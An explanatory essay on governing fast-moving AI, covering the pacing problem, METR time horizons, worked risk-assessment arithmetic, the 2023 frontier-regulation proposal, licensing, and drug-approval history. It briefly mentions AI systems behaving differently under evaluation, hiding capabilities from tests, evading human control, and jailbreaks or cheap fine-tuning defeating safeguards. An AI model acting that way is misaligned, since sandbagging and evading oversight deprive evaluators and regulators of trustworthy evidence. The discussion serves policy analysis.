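# Governing fast-moving technology and assessing the risks of powerful AI before deployment

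## Why rules lag behind technology, and what risk assessment involves

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. The problem is acute for artificial intelligence because developers bring out more capable systems every few months, while a statute usually takes years. Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. One response is pre-deployment assessment, in which someone identifies, analyses and judges a system's risks before it goes into use, and someone accountable then decides whether to accept the risks that remain. "Deployment" includes both internal deployment, when a developer's own staff and systems use a model, and external deployment, when the developer releases it to others.

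In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the legal scholar Gary Marchant (2011) argued that technology was accelerating while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures were gridlocked, agencies' rules had become rigid, and courts were very slow. As a result, he argued, some problems are governed by outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

US air pollution law provides an example of the first result. Congress tied a set of clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard, and in the same statute ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the old requirements unaltered would have been absurd. The introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which contains Marchant's chapter,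 points out that anyone paying attention could have foreseen this. Marchant mostly proposes ways to build change into the law: faster rule-making, clauses under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, compulsory reviews, and broad principles in place of detailed prescriptions.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Passing laws faster does not help if legislators do not know what the laws should say. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that people can change a technology early on but do not yet know enough about its harms. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow". His example, retold in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), was the car. In 1908 engineers could have altered its design easily, but nobody could foresee leaded petrol or urban smog. Decades later everyone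 could see the damage, but roads, suburbs and whole industries depended on the car as it was.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why knowledge of a technology's effects arrives late. An early technology is still changing, and its effects show only as firms build it into products, sell it widely and make it part of the economy, steps that also make it hard to change.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. In his view, decision-makers at the early stage act under ignorance, meaning they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone put probabilities on them. His remedy was to keep decisions correctable, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and undoing it costs little. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling draw out the practical advice, which is to keep several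 technical options alive, prefer low fixed costs when nobody knows what fixing an error will cost, and favour many small units over a few large ones. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the space shuttle, among other cases.

Croy's main objection is that correctability costs money, and the amount may be impossible to estimate in advance. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it or say how much correctability was worth paying for. Advice that depends on unknown costs gives little guidance in a particular case. Croy's own, more moderate position is that some technologies are easier to predict than others (an electric car in 1990 was far easier to foresee than a petrol car in 1908), and that developers should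 make sure at least some of the options they pursue are correctable.

This seems right, and it allows for using two methods together. Pre-deployment assessment relies on the partial foresight that Croy defends. Staged release means giving access to a system in steps, each conditional on the results of the previous one. This is close to Collingridge's own remedy.

### Where the delay comes from

Rules lag behind technology partly because of the procedure for making them. Legislators need time and a majority, and an agency has to consult, give reasons and defend its rule in court. These steps give the people affected a chance to object, which they could lose if the steps were cut.

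Expertise is scarce in government because private firms now develop most of the technology. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) observes that officials often lack the technical knowledge to act on what they see. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that many regulators cannot audit an AI model whose inner workings are opaque even to specialists.

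Even a well-staffed regulator cannot judge what nobody has measured or published. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that almost every leading developer publishes detailed results on what its models can do, but reporting on safety, fairness and similar qualities is patchy. The Index relied instead on incident databases, which held 362 reports for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. Wider use of AI and more diligent reporting could explain some of the increase.

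A sharper example of missing evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The developer Anthropic let METR examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster.

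Opposition from those the rules would bind also slows regulation. Currie and colleagues note that firms resist transparency requirements as a threat to their commercial secrets. Firms can also capture the agency that regulates them, so that it serves their interests. Collingridge also pointed to the influence of dominant experts. His example was Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Users can contribute to the delay too. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) includes among the causes of lag how quickly people adopt new tools and come to expect better ones.

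Each cause of the lag needs a different remedy. A fast-track procedure doesn't let regulators see redacted evidence, and requiring firms to disclose information achieves little if nobody in government can understand it.

### The case that existing law is enough

Some people dispute that law is failing. In 1996 the US judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the idea of a special law for cyberspace by comparing it to a "law of the horse". Courts had decided many cases about horse sales, horse races and people kicked by horses, but he argued that a lawyer would learn more from the general rules of property, contract and injury. He also warned that legislators make more mistakes when a technology is changing fast. On that view, some delay is useful because it gives legislators time to learn which harms are real before they pass a law.

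In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that people have met new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, with wonder, then fear, then legislation. He finds that the resulting special rules are brittle and protect established firms, and he prefers the general tools of the common law. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, is also confident that law can keep up, because he sees its purpose as regulating how people behave as technology changes.

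*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) gives a more careful account. Many technologies cause no legal problems. Others cause problems of several kinds, which talk of a "race" treats as one: new conduct may need its own rule, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, the old rule may cover too much or too little, or it may no longer serve a purpose. A court can often settle an unclear rule, but new conduct that needs a licensing system is a matter for a legislature.

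Currie and colleagues argue that general principles are no longer enough for AI. AI systems are opaque and act with some autonomy, their risks can spread through whole institutions, and the same system can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A customer-service chatbot, for example, poses little risk until someone uses it for mental-health advice. However, their leading example also shows that general law can work. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT within months of its release, using general data-protection law. It could act quickly because the law already covered the kind of harm it suspected.

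The case for special rules is stronger for harms that are very large or irreversible. Liability law acts after the injury, and it needs a traceable cause and a defendant able to pay. Waiting for the first case is a poor way to learn whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. According to the introduction to Marchant and colleagues' book, waiting until a technology is nearly on the market also means losing the chance to influence its design. There is therefore a good case for special rules for a fairly narrow class of AI risks, and general law may well be enough for much of the rest.

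### How fast AI is moving

The best-known measure of AI's speed is METR's "time horizon". METR gives models tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers then fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write that curve is

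$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It measures difficulty; it is not the time for which a model can work alone. Nor does it mean a coin-toss on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest.

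In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest AI time horizon (the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long it takes a person) would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March that guess already looked too cautious, as Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because the horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, published on 20 November, added much longer tasks. According to figures from The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finishes tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

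At that rate, the horizon would double between six and seven times in the two years a law might take to pass, growing about 100-fold. At the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, a little under two doublings a year, it would still grow more than tenfold.

Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Measurements are least reliable for long tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR acknowledged in January that its suite had few tasks the newest models could not do, and by May it was calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The November suite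 includes longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates. It is also unclear what a doubling means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Ordinary work is harder for AI models than the tests are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task their models complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes and 9 minutes, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Models also struggle with judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and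 its staff found none of them useful. Yet the newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" on that task, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

METR's study of Anthropic gives a second measure of speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. These numbers don't measure danger directly, but they suggest that an assessment goes out of date within months, and that a rule tied to one particular test may still be in force after that test is obsolete.

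### The steps of a risk assessment

Engineers, doctors and insurers assess risk in broadly the same order, and the international standard ISO 31000 sets out most of it. A small example shows the steps. A pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about over-the-counter medicines. (The chain and its figures are invented.)

**Identification.** The chain's staff list what could go wrong. The chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose, miss a bad combination of drugs or leak health details, and someone in distress might ask it how much of a drug is fatal. Staff consult pharmacists and past incidents, and they hire testers to try to provoke bad answers (red-teaming). The later steps cover only the hazards on this list.

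**Analysis.** Staff estimate how likely each hazard is and how bad it would be. The chain expects 20,000 questions about doses a month. Pharmacists try 3,000 test questions and judge 6 answers, or 0.2%, dangerous. At that rate, there would be about 40 dangerous answers a month.

**Evaluation.** Staff compare this figure with an acceptance criterion, the standard for judging the risk. They need to set it in advance, because people who have already paid for a system are inclined to find its results acceptable. The chain's criterion is at most one dangerous answer a month, and the chatbot exceeds that limit by a factor of 40. Nuclear regulators have used numerical criteria for decades. AI companies more often use a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers specified safeguards.

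To **treat** the risk, the chain can drop the project, narrow it or add safeguards. It limits the chatbot to quoting the package leaflet and sends all questions about children to a pharmacist. The chatbot then gives no dangerous answers to another 3,000 test questions.

That result is weaker than it looks. If the true rate of dangerous answers is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. After 3,000 clean tests, the chain can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which still allows 20 dangerous answers a month. The chain would need 60,000 clean tests to meet the criterion by testing alone.

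The chain instead has a pharmacist check every answer about a dose before the customer sees it. If the pharmacist catches 19 errors in 20, the upper estimate falls from 20 a month to 1. This just meets the criterion but leaves no safety margin, which is the gap kept between measured risk and the acceptable limit in case the measurement is wrong. Doubling the number of error-free tests to 6,000 halves the estimate and provides some margin. The pharmacist's catch rate also needs testing, because people who check a long run of correct answers tend to stop looking closely.

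**Acceptance.** Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. Risk acceptance is an accountable person's decision to take that risk, and here the chief pharmacist signs off on it. Test results alone can't settle the decision, because she must weigh some customers' convenience against possible harm to others. She might ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Her approval covers only the use of this version of the chatbot for these medicines, with a pharmacist checking the answers.

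**Monitoring.** Before launch, the chain decides what would make it withdraw the service. It starts with customers of five shops and reads a sample of conversations each week. If the supplier updates the underlying model, or customers start asking about prescription drugs, staff identify the risks again.

Frontier models make nearly every step harder. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to list every hazard. The arithmetic above assumes that test questions resemble real ones, but an attacker searches for the rare question that gets a dangerous answer. It also assumes that the system behaves the same way in testing and in use, but according to Zweifel-Keegan, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution has warned that some AI systems behave differently when under evaluation. Deciding which risks are acceptable is also harder, because the harm may fall on people who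 never used the model. The pharmacy can switch off its chatbot in a minute, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the copies.

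## The 2023 proposal to assess frontier models before release

In July 2023, 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), which remains the central statement of the case for assessing models before release. It focuses on general-purpose models that might be able to severely harm public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, or evading human control. The researchers thought that no model of the time could do these things, but that the next generation might, and that regulators should prepare for it.

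Some of the people who wrote the proposal worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have to follow the proposed rules. In a short summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager disclosed this and said it was healthy for readers to be suspicious.

### Three difficulties for regulators

The paper calls the first difficulty the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it, but particular abilities can improve suddenly, and nobody can test for every task. Abilities also grow after release. A later article, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024), points out that researchers had wide access to OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it did when told to think step by step. Further training on specialised data, or access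 to tools such as a search engine, can also make a model more capable.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably control what a released model does. Users find prompts that get around its safeguards ("jailbreaks"). The same ability is often useful to one user and dangerous when another has it, and the developer cannot tell the two users apart.

The proliferation problem arises because a frontier model costs much more to train than to run, which means many more people can misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on public websites. Imitating a model takes longer. Researchers needed about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Anderljung and colleagues warn that these examples may not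 be typical, and some of the copying was harmless or useful.

### Building blocks and safety standards

The paper proposes three building blocks for regulation. Experts, companies and civil society would develop safety standards and keep revising them. Regulators would learn what developers are doing through compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Governments would make sure developers comply, through measures ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licences.

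A licence could cover deployment, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug. It could also cover development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers use models internally. The authors compared a development licence to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the United States before anyone may test it. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate. They feared that imposing it on the models of 2023 would be excessive.

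Under the proposed initial safety standards, the developer would first test the model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what people intend. Independent experts would then examine the model with enough access, time and money to do more than a shallow check. These assessments would take place during and immediately after training, and also before training for frontier models. After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version, perhaps every three months, and before any large update.

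The results would determine how the developer could release the model:

| Finding | The paper's example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Release with careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on who receives the weights |
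| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them | Release with safeguards, such as identity checks and bans on some uses |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

The proposal counts an ability as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

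The paper sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether a model may be released. A developer must not release a model whose severe risks it cannot reduce "with sufficiently high confidence", but the paper doesn't define how high that is. Anderljung and Korinek later partly filled this gap by suggesting that companies should have to present a safety case for the riskiest systems, and that the regulator should probe the evidence and decide which risks are acceptable. They put the burden of proof on companies because the stakes are high and companies know far more about their models than regulators do.

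### The argument, premise by premise

The argument's first premise is that a new model may have a dangerous ability its developer does not know about. Releasing the model would give that ability to many people, some of them hostile, and the developer might not be able to take it back. Some of the harm these people could do, such as starting a pandemic, is irreversible, so a developer who waits for evidence from use may get it too late.

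This shows only that assessing models before release has some benefit. To conclude that models must be assessed before release, one also has to believe that tests find a useful share of the dangers, that someone acts on the results, and that the delay does less harm than it prevents. Most of the serious disagreement is about these premises.

A simple inequality puts them together. Assessment pays when

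$$p \times q \times L \times (1-r) > C \times t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model has a severe flaw, $q$ the chance that the assessment finds it, $L$ the loss if the flaw does its full damage, $r$ the share of that loss still avoidable after release, $C$ the cost of a month's delay and $t$ the number of months. The left-hand side is the expected loss that assessment prevents, assuming the developer fixes any flaw the assessment finds. The factor $1-r$ excludes damage that someone could have stopped after release anyway.

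As an illustration, with invented figures, let $p$ be 2% and $q$ 50%. Delay costs $400 million a month and the assessment takes two months, so the right-hand side is $800 million. The table gives the left-hand side:

| Full loss, $L$ | 95% avoidable later | 50% avoidable later | None avoidable later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 billion | $5 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $500 million | $1 billion |
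| $1 trillion | $500 million | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $5 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |

Assessment justifies the delay wherever the entry exceeds $800 million, which happens when the unavoidable part of the loss is more than $80 billion. On these figures, a $10 billion loss never justifies the delay. A $1 trillion loss does if half the damage is avoidable later, but not if 95% is. The form of release therefore matters, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, which raises $r$, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

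We can use the inequality to judge whether a given assessment is worth its cost, but not to decide how long to keep testing. Suppose every two months of testing halves the chance that a flaw is still hidden. For an irreversible loss of $1 trillion, testing would be better than no testing for delays of up to about four years. But the best time to stop is after about eight months, because each further month costs more than it is likely to save. For an irreversible loss of $100 billion, the best time to stop is after less than two months.

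The example also suggests why a developer left to itself might assess too little. Suppose it bears the whole cost of delay but only 5% of an irreversible $1 trillion loss. The assessment is then worth $10 billion to society but only $500 million to the developer, which has to spend $800 million on it. Economists usually propose a tax equal to the expected harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that such taxes generally fail when developers are more optimistic than society and regulators can't observe their beliefs, because an optimistic developer expects little harm and therefore a small tax bill. In their model, the best policy is for the regulator first to allow immediate release or require a trial with limited users, and after a trial to decide between wider release and withdrawal.

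Nobody knows $p$ or $L$ for a real frontier model to within a factor of ten, so the formula can't settle a particular case. It is more useful for identifying where people disagree, since each of the main objections to the 2023 proposal amounts to a claim about one of the formula's terms or about something the formula leaves out.

### Rules for harms nobody has seen

Rules written before a harm appears may target the wrong thing. Guha and colleagues (2024) argue that AI regulation "has its own alignment problem" because proposed rules often don't match society's values or aren't technically and institutionally feasible. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from the same work, adds that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a test is not straightforward and involves value judgments. It recommends adverse event reporting and third-party audits,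 which let a government learn about risks without a large new agency. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) argues that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product to be approved is hard to define.

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, makes a political version of the objection. Rules for future dangers impose burdens immediately, while the benefits come later and voters may never notice them. Advocates also lose credibility when vivid warnings fail to come true. He thinks this happened with warnings about AI-assisted pathogens, after early evidence suggested that existing models posed limited risk. He would have put the effort into government AI safety institutes, which build expertise without provoking much opposition and can speak with authority once the risks are concrete.

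Anderljung and colleagues concede much of this. They admit that their definition of frontier AI is too imprecise for a law, warn that premature rules could become rigid, and want investment in standards and tests before strict enforcement. Anderljung and Korinek add that the burden should fall if AI turns out less risky than feared. The first steps they propose are therefore close to what Leicht and Stanford HAI recommend. The remaining dispute is over how much harm to wait for before making assessment compulsory. Leicht accepts that his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, without a serious but survivable accident first.

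The 2023 proposal was right to include cyberattacks, at least, among the risks to assess. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Licences and incumbents

Large AI companies were among the best-known supporters of licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024) records that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, endorsed it before the US Senate. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* describes Altman's proposal for a new agency to license work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and argues that licensing alone would not be effective oversight.

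The essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that a licensing regime would leave a few firms in control of the most advanced models. If thousands of products relied on one model, they would all share its security flaws. Those firms would also gain political influence and could dismiss critics as outsiders without expertise. The essay adds that licensing would be hard to enforce, because malicious developers would ignore it and training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. The essay concludes that licensing would gain a few years at most.

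Anderljung and Korinek reply that the rules would reach only the handful of companies able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. They acknowledge that the market at the frontier could become more concentrated, and propose subsidizing smaller developers and using competition law against abuses. The rules' narrow scope protects firms that stay small but does less for a firm trying to catch up with the leaders, which would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. The subsidies and competition enforcement also depend on separate government action, which may not happen.

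The enforcement problem seems less damaging. A few years can help a lot if people use them to repair software or prepare for a pandemic. Once an ability is widely available, another model with the same ability adds little risk by the paper's own definition, and regulators could drop the assessment requirement for it. A law can also make assessment compulsory without a licence, by requiring tests and outside scrutiny and penalising firms that skip them.

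### What delay costs

Delaying a model's release deprives people of both a useful product and whatever they would have learned from using it. Anderljung and colleagues themselves quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds this into a model with two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit $b$ in each period and, with probability $\mu$, damage $d$ greater than $b$. Full use in the first period reveals whether the damage is real. If society can then stop, the expected value of going ahead is

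$$b-\mu d+\delta(1-\mu)b$$

where $\delta$ is the weight given to the second period. Take damage four times the benefit and a $\delta$ of 0.9. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of damage is below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to about 39%, because a bad first period is the price of finding out. If adoption is irreversible, however, immediate full use is best only below about 15%.

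Reversibility therefore matters a great deal here, as $r$ did in the earlier example. It also matters whether people can learn about a danger without using the product. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that knowledge of the risks comes with time, and find that adoption should be gradual. If potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption. Laboratory tests can reveal some dangers, such as a model's knowledge of pathogens, but others depend on how millions of people behave. A trial with a limited number of users is a sensible compromise, and Guerreiro and colleagues favour this policy.

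If there is a chance $s$ that another developer will release an equally dangerous model during the delay, the benefit of assessing this one is multiplied by $1-s$. In the example with a $1 trillion loss, half of which could be avoided later, the two-month assessment is still worth its cost when $s$ is 80%, but not when it is 90%. Binding every major developer by the same rule would lower $s$, which is a reason to do so. Companies might respond by moving abroad. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, wherever the developer is based, because few companies would give up a large market. This would not stop a hostile state, or a foreign developer that publishes its weights.

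Delay can also hold back defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights when sophisticated attackers may obtain a substitute sooner than ordinary defenders. In his baseline, the average wait for a substitute is about 1.05 years for these attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. If waiting times are exponentially distributed, 61% of the attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year, but only about 15% and 11% would after two months. A short assessment therefore delays both groups by almost the same amount, and the imbalance becomes serious only if the restriction lasts. Commey doesn't conclude that release is better, because casual attackers, who have no other route to the capability, gain most from open publication, and each of the four release policies he compares comes out best under some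 assumptions.

### Tests that miss flaws

Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* lists ways a dangerous model can pass an assessment before release. Some abilities appear only in real use, or after someone adds tools or further training, and further training can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. An advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Someone might also steal the model before testing is finished. The Centre concludes that governments should decide in advance which systems are too dangerous to build, and require guarantees before development starts.

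Weak tests lower $q$. If an assessment finds only 10% of severe flaws, the unavoidable loss needed to justify two months' delay in the worked example rises from $80 billion to $400 billion. Assessment would then be worthwhile for fewer dangers, though still for some of the worst. More troublingly, a clean result might make people careless, so that they monitor the model less and $r$ falls. Anderljung and colleagues recognise that shallow audits can give false assurance, which is one reason they want assessments to continue after release.

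The Centre's criticism does hold for theft and internal accidents, because better testing at the point of release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier. The 2023 paper partly anticipates this criticism by proposing security requirements, assessments before training and possible development licences, but it discusses these much less than assessment before deployment.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

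A rule about frontier models needs a way to identify them. The 2023 paper suggested starting with the amount of computing power used in training, which it described as a rough proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that the law should identify large developers instead. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, the Californian bill that relied on training computation and that the governor vetoed in 2024.

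Regulating companies once they discover that their models have dangerous abilities would give them a reason not to look for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead give the example of a law covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators can follow changes in spending more easily than changes in training methods.

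The duties would also cover the company's activities as a whole. Some risks don't come from a model itself, such as a developer failing to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models that are tolerable separately may also be dangerous in combination, if one is a capable agent and the other can provide information about biological threats. Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when an altered model counts as new. The developer could report its findings at regular intervals and whenever it makes a major decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially.

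A company might split itself up to stay under the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related firms as one, and that evasion by so few developers would be obvious. They have a weaker answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities spread to cheap models from small firms. They suggest hardening infrastructure against attack, but admit they have no very good way to regulate the models themselves.

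Their proposal changes who is covered more than what assessment involves. It is compatible with anything from disclosure to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants, and they do not choose between these. Someone still has to examine a particular system before its release. It seems better to decide whom to regulate company by company, and to supervise security and internal use at that level, while assessing major releases separately.

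### What had become law or practice by late 2026

Legislators most readily took up the 2023 proposal's provisions on visibility. Within four months of the paper, President Biden issued an executive order requiring reports on the largest models, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

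Outside scrutiny and limited trials had come into use, largely without legislation. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of the trial stage in their model. They recall that people found the idea implausible when they first presented it. Companies had also written their own protocols linking test results to safeguards.

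It is harder to say whether the United States had licensing. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that an executive order of June 2026 ruled out compulsory licences before deployment. But Mills also reports that in the same month, after researchers found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed export licences for them. An export licence is much narrower than the general permission to deploy that the 2023 paper discussed, but it lets a government delay a model's distribution.

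Congress was considering something closer to the original idea. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. By 4 December there were three more proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Under these, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

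None of these federal proposals had become law 41 months after the paper appeared. In that time, the length of task that the best models can complete would have doubled about six times, even at the slower pace of 2019 to 2025.

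## Drug approval: testing in phases

New medicines in the United States have needed approval before release for more than sixty years, and the MONITOR bill would require the same for AI. A company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and that it works. It tests the drug on people in phases, usually starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with thousands of patients.

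### How proof before sale became law

A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove bad ones, but only after they had reached the market. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that by the 1930s most people agreed the law was obsolete but disagreed on what should replace it. According to *Part II* of the FDA's own history, a new bill then sat in Congress for five years.

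In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. Nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required testing. *Elixirs, diluents* puts the death toll at 105, and many of the dead were children. In 1938 Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to prove a drug's safety before selling it.

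However, the new law's default was weak, because a company could start selling a drug 60 days after filing its application unless the FDA objected. Companies also routinely sent unapproved drugs to doctors to try on their patients, as Clarke describes in *50 Years Ago*.

Thalidomide exposed both weaknesses. Doctors in many other countries were prescribing this sedative for morning sickness when a company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, found the safety evidence inadequate and refused to approve the drug, despite pressure from the company. In 1961 reports began to link it to severe birth defects, and the worldwide total passed ten thousand cases. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market, but according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the company had already supplied it to 1,200 doctors,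 and 17 deformed babies were born in the United States. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates that about 20,000 Americans had taken the drug in what was nominally a clinical trial.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices and misleading advertising, and had made little progress. After thalidomide, both houses passed his bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using well-controlled studies, and to get patients' informed consent. They also could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it.

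Each law took years to prepare and then passed within about a year of a disaster. The 1938 law came soon after the first sulfa drugs, but by then the United States had relied for three decades on a law that allowed untested medicines. Carpenter and Ezell note that the system took most of a century to develop.

### From animals to the market

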